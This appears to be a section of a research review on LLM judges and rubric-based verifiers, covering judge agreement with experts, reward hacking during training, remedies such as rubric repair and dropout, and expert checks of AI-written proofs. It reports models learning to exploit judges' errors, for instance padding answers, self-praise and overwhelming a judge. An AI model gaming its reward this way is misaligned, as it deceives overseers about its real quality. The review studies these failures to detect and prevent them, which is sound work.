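A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, so consistency alone doesn't show that it is reliable. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) measured both consistency and agreement with experts to choose a judge for the rubrics their system writes. They tested four models on more than 3,400 pairs from ProfBench, a set of professional tasks in fields such as finance and consulting. Each pair has a response and an expert-written criterion, and experts had labelled whether the response met the criterion.

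GPT-5 mini judged the pairs eight times. Its runs agreed with one another on 97.2% of criteria (kappa 0.94), but its kappa with the experts was only 0.58. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had kappas of 0.56 to 0.58 with the experts, and switching to ProfBench's own prompt made little difference.

Majority voting can't close this gap. If two runs differ on only 2.8% of criteria, a vote can change at most about 2.8% of the verdicts. GPT-5 mini's verdicts differed from the experts' on 27.5% of a subset of 367 criteria, and nearly all of those differences must recur on every run.

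Tkachenko and colleagues also had non-experts label the same 367 criteria. The non-experts agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time (kappa 0.28), while GPT-5 mini agreed with them 72.5% of the time (kappa 0.46). A developer who checks a judge against labels from ordinary annotators could therefore mistake the annotators' errors for the judge's.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on RuVerBench than on ProfBench, with a kappa of about 0.89 on RuVerBench's research reports (assuming its two error rates there were equal) compared with 0.58 on ProfBench. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria from RuVerBench and reviewed every disputed label. ProfBench's criteria may also call for professional knowledge, and its judges saw the response and the criterion but not the original task. Tkachenko and colleagues don't report how often ProfBench's experts agree with one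 another, so some of the models' apparent errors could be errors in the labels.

Models also differ in how generously they grade, even when they rank systems the same way. Tkachenko and colleagues had three judges score the same medical answers against criteria written by physicians. The average score was 0.74 from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 from GPT-5 mini and 0.57 from Claude Sonnet 5. All three scored these answers about 0.03 higher than those of a competing system. So a rubric score can help compare two systems even when its absolute value depends mostly on the judge.

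### Known biases and their remedies

Rao and Callison-Burch list several weaknesses of language-model judges and build a remedy for each into their grading software.

| Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The order of the options affects the verdict | Shuffle the options |
| Verdicts vary between runs and between models | Combine several judges |
| One quality of an answer colours the judgment of another | Judge each criterion in a separate call |
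| The output doesn't contain enough information | Let the judge abstain |
| Nobody can see why the judge decided as it did | Require a reason for every verdict |

None of these remedies checks whether the stated reasons are true. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model may make up its explanation after reaching a verdict, and that explanations don't replace human review. A meta-verifier would address part of this problem. The software also has no specific remedy for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

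Peng and colleagues' coding sessions strongly support separate calls, but the evidence for the other remedies is weaker. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Their default settings, which include shuffling and a few worked examples, raised the share of exactly correct verdicts by 3.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Turning off only the shuffling lowered GPT-5.4-nano's share by 4.3 points but raised Llama's by 4.6. The choice of model mattered far more, with Gemini exactly correct on 60% of verdicts, GPT-5.4-nano on 51% and Llama on 19%. Small differences mean little because each setting ran only once and a language model wrote the reference labels.

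A judge's measured agreement with the reference also depends on the type of scale. On the full set of 100 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference on 87% of yes-or-no verdicts about factual accuracy. On criteria with several levels, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time but came within one level 85–93% of the time. It also identified 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

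### Training compared with prompting

Most of these results come from judges that received a rubric only in their instructions, not in training. These include all the models in RuVerBench, the four that Tkachenko and colleagues tested, and the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's software. Ball's verifiers were trained on rubrics, but the evidence for their accuracy is Ball's own figures. Su and colleagues also explored training verifiers, but with reference answers rather than rubrics as the standard.

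A test on chemistry exams gives a more direct comparison. Human graders marked 1,240 student answers to four university questions, using 27 yes-or-no criteria. In an earlier study, other researchers trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on some of these marks. It was right on 86.8% of decisions about answers it hadn't seen, while GPT-4 scored 70.9% in that study. On the same data split, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash was right on 78.0% with instructions alone and 80.7% with five graded examples.

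Training on human marks thus put a small model 6 points ahead of a much more capable one. But the test suits a trained judge unusually well, because RoBERTa had learned from many other answers to the same four questions and could pick up how these graders applied each criterion. A verifier for general use has to judge answers to questions it has never seen. RoBERTa also gives a verdict without reasons, so the result isn't evidence for or against meta-verification. A stronger current model might close the gap with instructions alone.

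### Where experts agree

A developer can't train or test a verifier well on a property that experts disagree about. The table lists how much people agreed with each other in these studies.

| Property | Who judged it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Single criteria for reports and coding sessions | Two trained teams (Peng and colleagues) | 0.81 |
| Soundness of an argument | Experts with a rubric (Ball) | 0.73 |
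| Validity of a proof | Experts with a rubric (Ball) | 0.71 |
| Correctness of code | Experts with a rubric (Ball) | 0.68 |
| Good medical advice, with no further criteria | Five annotators (Ball) | 0.42 |
| Criteria for professional tasks | Non-experts against experts (Tkachenko and colleagues) | 0.28 |

Kappa depends on how common each answer is and how many options there are, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the overall order is plausible. People agree least when the question is broad or they lack the knowledge to answer it, and most on narrow criteria, partly because Peng and colleagues removed the vague ones.

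Code is a partial exception, because a developer can run it on test cases instead of relying on people's opinions. Tests can expose errors that several readers overlooked, although they can also miss errors in cases nobody thought to include. There is usually no such test for an argument or medical advice, so experts' judgment is the best standard available.

Splitting a broad question into narrow criteria makes agreement easier but can leave out part of what people care about, as the question about approved drugs left out the diagnosis. Some questions remain open even when the context is fixed, and Ball leaves beauty, originality and humour to human preferences.

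## What happens when a model is trained against a verifier

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests on fixed sets of outputs. During training, the model writes more of whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, so the verifier's error rate can rise above the rate measured in those tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured reward without getting better at the task.

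Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time. Another 1% of its answers contain errors that the verifier misses, and the verifier rejects the remaining 69%. If training eliminates the rejected answers and makes all accepted answers more common by the same factor, about 3% of the final answers will be wrong. On a harder problem, where 0.5% of the initial answers are correct and the verifier again wrongly accepts 1%, about 67% of the final answers will be wrong. The verifier's true negative rate (TNR) is about 99% on both problems, so its test score doesn't reveal the difference.

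### Which errors a model learns to exploit

In this calculation, the model only keeps errors that it already made. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two explanations of hacking: it comes from the original model, or training amplifies it. Amplification is plausible because a model uses the same parameters for every question. A correct answer earns reward on one question, but a trick that works on thousands of questions earns reward on all of them. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrongly accepted answer while keeping the rate of false acceptances fixed. They found that sharing can suppress hacking as well as amplify it.

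*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews training with verifiers that compare answers to a reference. In one case, a certain word triggered the verifier to wrongly accept any answer containing it, and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because the extra reward was too small. In another experiment, training collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed.

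A model cannot exploit a verifier's errors if they have no pattern. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites an experiment that added random errors to a verifier for school mathematics, in which false rejections did more damage than false acceptances. The paper also notes that an audit before training measures how much wrong output a verifier accepts, but not what a model trained against that verifier will learn.

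Models can also learn to exploit language-model judges. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent rewarded by the benchmark's verifier learned to write increasingly complex text that overwhelmed the judge. Adding a general check on style stopped this.

### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

The most detailed study of the problem is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria. The verifier judged the answer against them, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned.

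The model was trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same criteria to the same answers, but its verdicts weren't used in training. If the verifier's score rises and the panel's doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the verifier credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected. The table also gives scores on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote.

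| | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | gpt-oss-120b as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench at start, peak and end (medical runs) | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

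With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, so exploitation wasted the later training and reversed some of the earlier gain. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points when the team trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

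Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger verifier reduces exploitation without ending it. The reduction is clear, but the remaining 15–28% may not all be exploitation. A criterion can gain credit because the verifier made a chance mistake on one answer but not on the previous one, and such mistakes would count toward that figure even if the model had learned nothing from them. The panel may also have rejected some credits that were right, since gpt-oss-120b matched human experts about as well as the panel members did on a separate set of answers that the experts had graded.

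The team sorted 53,447 rejected credits by cause, using language models to describe and classify them. The causes fell into three groups of similar size:

- The criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them (36.0%).
- The verifier credited something that the answer implied or left out (34.6%).
- The answer covered a related idea or the general topic, but not the specific point (29.4%).

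The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The model seems to have learned to trigger ordinary judging mistakes more often rather than to find unusual ones. Judges in the fixed test by Peng and colleagues also accepted partial evidence, so a test can show which kinds of mistake a model will exploit, even if it can't show how common they will become.

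### When the rubric leaves something out

A model can also raise its reward when the verifier applies every criterion correctly, because the rubric may omit something that matters. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained against gpt-oss-120b. The same three panel models judged the answers once with the rubric and once without it.

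The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Excluding ties, the majority favored the trained model with the rubric and the original model without it on 304 of 432 questions. The judges were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what they were asked to judge.

Without the rubric, the judges scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. Training also lengthened the average answer from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

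The rubrics encouraged this growth. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. Raising the first group's satisfaction rate by one point therefore adds about ten times as much to the score as raising the second's. Training raised the first rate from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

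This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say. On a given question, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria made more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of incorrect claims hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. These are correlations, and the team did not test whether a more balanced rubric would prevent the decline.

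The judges who worked without a rubric weren't neutral either, because they were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalises what the rubric encouraged. On HealthBench questions, where penalties make up a larger share of the weight, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

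A better verifier reduced this problem too. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier shrank the overall decline from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. All these results come from one training run per setting, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the trained model's own probabilities. The model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions. The team then calculates how probable the model finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

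self-internalization gap = average log-probability without rubric − average log-probability with rubric

The averages are per token, so longer answers don't automatically have a larger gap. If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50 = −0.22. If training raises the second probability to 0.47, the gap shrinks to −0.06. A gap near zero means that the model writes much the same with or without the rubric.

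Answers written with the rubric in view are a useful target because they are good by the panel's standard. Even before training, the model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when it could see the criteria and 0.25 when it couldn't. If the model learns to exploit the verifier, the answers it writes without the rubric can become less like these.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising until the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

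However, the gap cannot be used to detect an incomplete rubric, because the target answers follow the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until training ended, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

### Planting a known weakness

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which weaknesses a judge has or when the model finds them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a weakness themselves. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second looked for an irrelevant feature. The model's reward was

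reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus was 1 if the feature was present and 0 if it wasn't. The team could then follow the rubric score and the bonus separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction following and medical questions, with four features: certain words, a particular format, a friendly closing tone, and praise for its own answer.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The team counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus was adding substantially to the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

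| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Medical questions | Friendly tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

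The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each task, a lower ratio went with a later start. One explanation is that training on the rubric also reinforces any feature that good answers tend to have, so the model produces it more often and receives the bonus sooner. With only six runs, self-praise could also be slow to emerge for some other reason.

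Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread quickly, rising by at least 40 points within 100 steps. The format spread more slowly. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A weakness that takes skill to exploit may therefore do damage more slowly.

Training with a bonus made the model worse in some runs. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language-model judge, some of the affected models lost little or nothing. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge rewards some of the same features. A developer who uses a similar judge to check for hacking could miss it.

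The team also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when exploitation began. It is given the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version compared early and late answers, ran its own analyses, and came within 20 steps of the start on average. Most of its error came from the format run. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases.

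All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The planted weaknesses were simple and came one at a time, whereas a real judge has many that overlap. The agent read the logs after the runs had finished, and it would have to read them during training to prevent any damage.

### Repairing the rubric before training

One remedy is to look for gaps in the rubric before a model can exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe RubricArmor, which uses language models to attack and repair each rubric for up to seven rounds:

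1. An attacker writes a bad answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion.
2. If the verifier gives it full marks, a separate judge checks whether it really has a serious defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria survive.

An answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place the city in Asia. A verifier using a rubric that covers only the capital would give this answer full marks. The repair is to add a check on the city's location.

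The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best earlier method. The figure was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer that had them, which amounts to a model criticising its own rubric. Most of the benefit therefore came from writing bad answers and confirming their defects.

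Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also led on every measure that adjusted for length or style, which suggests they weren't just writing longer answers. The researchers call this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. A direct test would track the training reward and an independent measure of quality over time, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. The repairs depend on a language model identifying each defect, so a defect that it rates as acceptable will stay out of the rubric.

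### Varying the criteria during training

Another remedy is to make the rubric less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well.

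Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, then scored them on separate benchmarks. The table gives the judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The dropout runs left out about half of the criteria.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, full rubric | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Highest score, dropout | 31.5% | 69.8% |
| Average over steps 400–600, full rubric | 28.2% | 50.4% |
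| Average over steps 400–600, dropout | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and by 21.5 without it. Stopping training near the peak would have helped more than dropout did, even with the full rubric. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token, but a developer could find the peak by running it only occasionally.

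Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and doing so improved scores from the stronger judge at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered scores. In medicine, the late average fell to 27.0%, below the result with the full rubric, perhaps because the weighting put more pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit. Each condition had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

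### What meta-verification can fix

The meta-verifier's main purpose is to reject faults that the verifier invented. This could help in training, because a valid answer can lose its reward over an invented fault. In the experiment with random errors, false rejections did more damage than false acceptances. But reward hacking depends on false acceptances, and a meta-verifier like DeepSeek's can do little to prevent them.

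| Problem | What the verifier reports | What the meta-verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier invents a fault in a good answer | A false objection | Reject the objection |
| The verifier misses a fault | No fault | Nothing |
| The verifier credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet | A false reason for giving credit | Reject it, if its instructions cover reasons for credit |
| The rubric omits an important criterion | A correct report under the rubric | Nothing |

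Mahmoud and colleagues often found the third problem. Their verifiers had to explain each credit they gave, so a meta-verifier could check whether the explanation covered every part of the criterion. DeepSeek's meta-verifier would need different instructions to do this, because it is told to ignore anything a report says in a proof's favour. None of these studies tested such a check during training.

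DeepSeek's results also give no reason to think that meta-verification made the reward harder to exploit, because the scores that determine a proof's reward did not become more accurate.

DeepSeek addresses the problem by repeatedly retraining the verifier. In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier and then the generator, whose new proofs became training examples for the next verifier. From the second round, the verifier started from a model that combined the skills of verifying and generating proofs. Mahmoud and colleagues kept their verifiers fixed, so their results don't show how well retraining the verifier would work.

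Retraining the verifier helps only if the new proofs get the right labels, and automatic labelling can mark a flawed proof as perfect if the verifier rarely or never detects its error.

Retraining the verifier also leaves the rubric unchanged. This matters less for proofs than for medical advice, because a rubric that requires a complete and correct argument covers every mathematical error, while a checklist covers only the items its author listed. The verifier also stays fixed within each round, which gives the generator time to exploit it. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score stopped improving after about 250 steps.

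Outside labels on a sample of current outputs could reveal errors that the verifier never detects. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some of a model's answers for correctness during training and using the results to correct the updates. In contextual bandits, which are simple problems with one decision each, this reduced hacking and increased correctness. Auditing proofs would require experts. Shao and colleagues don't report how the verifier's scores compared with expert grades as the generator improved, so the extent of any exploitation is unknown.

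## Proofs checked by experts in contests and research

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek let DeepSeekMath-V2 work on hard contest problems until it found no errors in its own proofs, then gave the best proofs to mathematicians to read. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since released proofs of research-level statements, and mathematicians have read many of those too. A search that continues until the verifier accepts a proof is a harder test for the verifier than a fixed set of proofs, because the verifier could mistakenly accept any wrong proof produced along the way.

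### DeepSeek's search

The search keeps a pool of candidate proofs for each problem and improves them in rounds:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and 64 reports on each, which makes 4,096 reports.
2. The search selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores. It pairs each with eight of its reports, chosen at random but with a preference for reports that name a fault.
3. For each of these 512 pairs, the model writes a new version of the proof, and the new versions join the pool.
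4. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

The stopping rule is pessimistic verification on a large scale, and it reliably rejects proofs with errors that the verifier detects fairly often. If each report independently has a 20% chance of finding an error, a proof with that error will pass all 64 checks about once in 1.6 million tries. If the chance is 10%, it will pass about once in 850. Sixteen rounds can produce 8,192 new proofs, so if every proof contained an error with a 10% chance of detection, about ten would pass, and the search needs only one. The rule therefore offers little protection against an error that the generator makes often and the verifier rarely detects.

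The table gives the experts' assessments. The CMO is China's national olympiad, and the Putnam is the American undergraduate contest.

| Contest | Problems | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024 | 6 | 4 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 12 | 11 | 98.3% |

The model also earned partial credit on a fifth CMO problem. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, with minor errors in one proof, while the best human contestant scored 90.

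### What the contest results show about the verifier

The proofs of all 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. For the other four problems, Shao and colleagues write only that the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs. The share of accepted proofs that were correct was therefore between 83% (20 out of 24), if all four of those proofs passed, and 100%, if none did. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a verifier whose accepted proofs are correct only 86% of the time.

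This is a good result for a verifier trained on a rubric, but it may be largely due to the generator. If most of the proofs in the pool are correct by the last round, even a lenient verifier will usually accept a correct one. The four unsolved problems are better evidence about the verifier, since it had to keep rejecting wrong proofs there, but four is a very small sample. The experts were working for DeepSeek, and Shao and colleagues don't say how many read each proof or whether they knew the score the model had given it.

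Models can also reach gold-medal level without a rubric-trained verifier. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) cites a system by Huang and Yang that combines a solver and a verifier through hand-written instructions. With it, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each reached gold-medal level on the same 2025 IMO. To isolate the effect of training its verifier, DeepSeek would have had to repeat its search with an untrained one and have experts read the proofs from both searches without knowing which search produced them.

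### Aletheia on open Erdős problems

Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, has three parts, each of which calls a Gemini model. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it, and a reviser repairs it. The process continues until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. Feng and colleagues describe prompting the verifier and do not mention training it on a rubric. They separated the verifier from the generator because the model then found flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that the model's earlier reasoning may mislead it, or that training may encourage it to bluff.

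In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how many solutions survived each stage:

| Stage | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Passed by Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Clear enough for people to grade | 200 |
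| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

The verifier had accepted all 200 graded solutions, but 137 were fundamentally flawed, so only 31.5% were correct. This percentage is approximate because most of the mathematicians who did the first round of grading were not specialists in the relevant field, and the team had asked them to narrow the list quickly, even if that made some judgments less accurate.

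Another 50 solutions were valid proofs of the wrong statement. Some technical terms have several accepted meanings, and Aletheia often used one that made the problem trivial. In other cases, the database or Erdős had left out a condition. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as the database stated it, but outside experts then explained that Erdős's own wording was faulty. A verifier given the same wording has no basis for rejecting such a proof. Only 6.5% of the accepted solutions correctly answered the intended question.

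Eight of the 13 remaining problems already had solutions in the literature, and the mathematicians describe the search for existing solutions as the hardest part of the project. They had counted nine new results before further investigation reduced the number to five, and their next paper counts four. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate at proving theorems. The 13 include solutions found in the literature, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were really open.

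Myers and Asher (2026) discussed the project in a forum thread for users of Lean, a proof assistant. Myers observed that formal proofs could help separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones. Such proofs would help much less in deciding whether the statements were worth proving.

### Why the share falls when few candidates are correct

Aletheia's verifier rejected an estimated 76–78% of the wrong proofs it checked on the Erdős problems. This true negative rate is slightly higher than GPT-5.5-xhigh's on the harder-to-judge proofs in VerifierBench, so the verifier's error rate was not unusually high. The estimate ignores the 12 unclear cases and assumes that each of the other 688 problems produced one candidate proof. The verifier rejected 488 of these proofs and accepted 200, of which 63 were correct and 137 were wrong. If it accepted every correct proof, there were 625 wrong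 proofs in total, and it accepted about 22% of them. If it accepted only half of the correct proofs, there were 126 correct proofs and 562 wrong ones, and it accepted about 24% of the wrong ones.

The problem was the large number of wrong proofs to reject. The next table shows a hypothetical verifier that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 22% of wrong ones. It judges three sets of 1,000 candidate proofs that differ only in how many are correct.

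| Correct candidates | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 22 | 97% |
| 600 | 540 | 88 | 86% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, it rejects 702 of the 900 wrong proofs, but the 198 it accepts outnumber all the correct proofs in the set. For 95% of the proofs it accepts to be correct, it could accept at most about 5 of the 900 wrong ones.

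The results Feng and colleagues report for Aletheia on easier problems follow the same pattern. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems, and human experts gave these solutions an average of 98.3% of the points. It answered fewer than 60% of PhD-level exercises, and over 82% of those answers were correct. A drop in the share of candidate solutions that were correct could explain most of the fall from 98% to 82% to 31.5%, even if the verifier's error rates stayed the same. The error rates probably changed too, since errors in advanced proofs tend to be subtler and the team used different versions of the underlying model.

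Repeated attempts make the effect stronger. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong proof 5% of the time. If the generator can't solve a problem and submits ten wrong proofs, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is about 40%, assuming the verdicts are independent. When the generator can solve a problem, it usually finds a correct proof early and stops, so the verifier has the most chances to make a mistake on problems the generator can't solve. The 22% estimated for the Erdős problems is an error rate per problem, so the rate for a single reading may have been considerably lower.

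DeepSeek's search, which makes thousands of attempts per problem, has the same difficulty. This is partly why it requires 64 clean reports. It worked on contest problems that its generator could mostly solve, so we can't infer from its 20 correct proofs what share would be correct on a list of open problems.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research. They already knew the answers and kept them encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions. The Erdős list had left doubt about whether a question made sense or already had a published answer, and this approach removed most of that doubt.

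Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia with different underlying models. As a second check, Gemini 3 Deep Think was prompted to review each solution as a journal referee would and mark it correct, fixable or wrong. This check led to one proof being removed and two others being revised. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that the two versions ended up with 12 solutions to the same six problems and none for the other four.

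| Experts' verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 8 |
| Disputed, with 5 of 7 experts calling it correct | 1 |
| Critically flawed | 1 |
| Inadequate | 1 |
| Misread the question | 1 |

Therefore, 67% of the accepted solutions were correct, or 75% if the disputed one is counted as correct. The team published a better headline result, six problems solved out of six attempted, because they counted the better of the two solutions to each problem. They acknowledge using their own expertise to choose it. A user without that expertise would have received two approved solutions to problem 7, one of which was wrong.

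The proof of problem 7 was one of the two revised in the referee check, but the revision left a fatal error in place. The proof used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without establishing the finiteness conditions that the rule needs. The question's authors had warned of this fallacy in their comments.

The experts disagreed about whether the proof for problem 8 was complete. None of them reported an error, but two thought that a key step left out too much detail. GPT-5.5-xhigh and the graders of VerifierBench often differed over the same kind of omission. Some of the experts had ties to Google, though at least two academic mathematicians assessed each problem.

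Aletheia did much better here than on the Erdős problems. Feng and colleagues credit improvements to the agent and the models behind it. The questions probably helped too. Each had a known answer with a short proof, so more of the candidate solutions were likely to be correct, which raises the share of correct solutions among those accepted.

OpenAI published attempts at all ten questions. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company believed at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had initially believed the same of its proof of problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the official comments and other mathematicians' analysis. If the remaining five are right, five of the six proofs it had believed in were correct, or 83%. This figure is little help in judging any automatic verifier, because OpenAI's staff sometimes picked the best of several attempts, suggested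 strategies to retry and passed on comments from experts. They also had ChatGPT help to verify the proofs. OpenAI published sample prompts meant to imitate its staff's exchanges with the models, but its announcement doesn't report how often ChatGPT was right.

In a stricter test in June, the organisers ran four systems themselves on ten new problems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs, written by academic teams, that prompt publicly available models. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each one. For seven problems, at least one solution needed minor revisions or none. On one problem, no system made substantial progress.

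This test is more independent than the developers' own, but it doesn't measure how well the systems judge their own solutions, because the rules required a solution to every problem. A system could not return nothing, as Aletheia had done in February. The referees' comments show which faults remained after the systems' own checks. Solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes by calling it standard. Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed result, although the academic teams' programs tried to check citations.

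DeepSeek's method is hard to apply to research partly because it requires a proof to include proofs of any published results it uses, a rule that would exclude most research papers. A verifier for research has to allow citations, so it must find each source and check that it contains the result the proof relies on. Web searches helped Aletheia stop inventing papers, but it then sometimes cited real papers for results they don't contain. Nobody in these exercises tested a verifier trained on a rubric for research proofs.

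### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that they form 372 families of results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. OpenAI named no human authors. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

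Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Liu doesn't say how many had Lean proofs or how the model checked the rest, so we can't tell whether its verifier was trained on a rubric. In August, OpenAI had published only ten results from its Astra model, and its staff helped to formalise those proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

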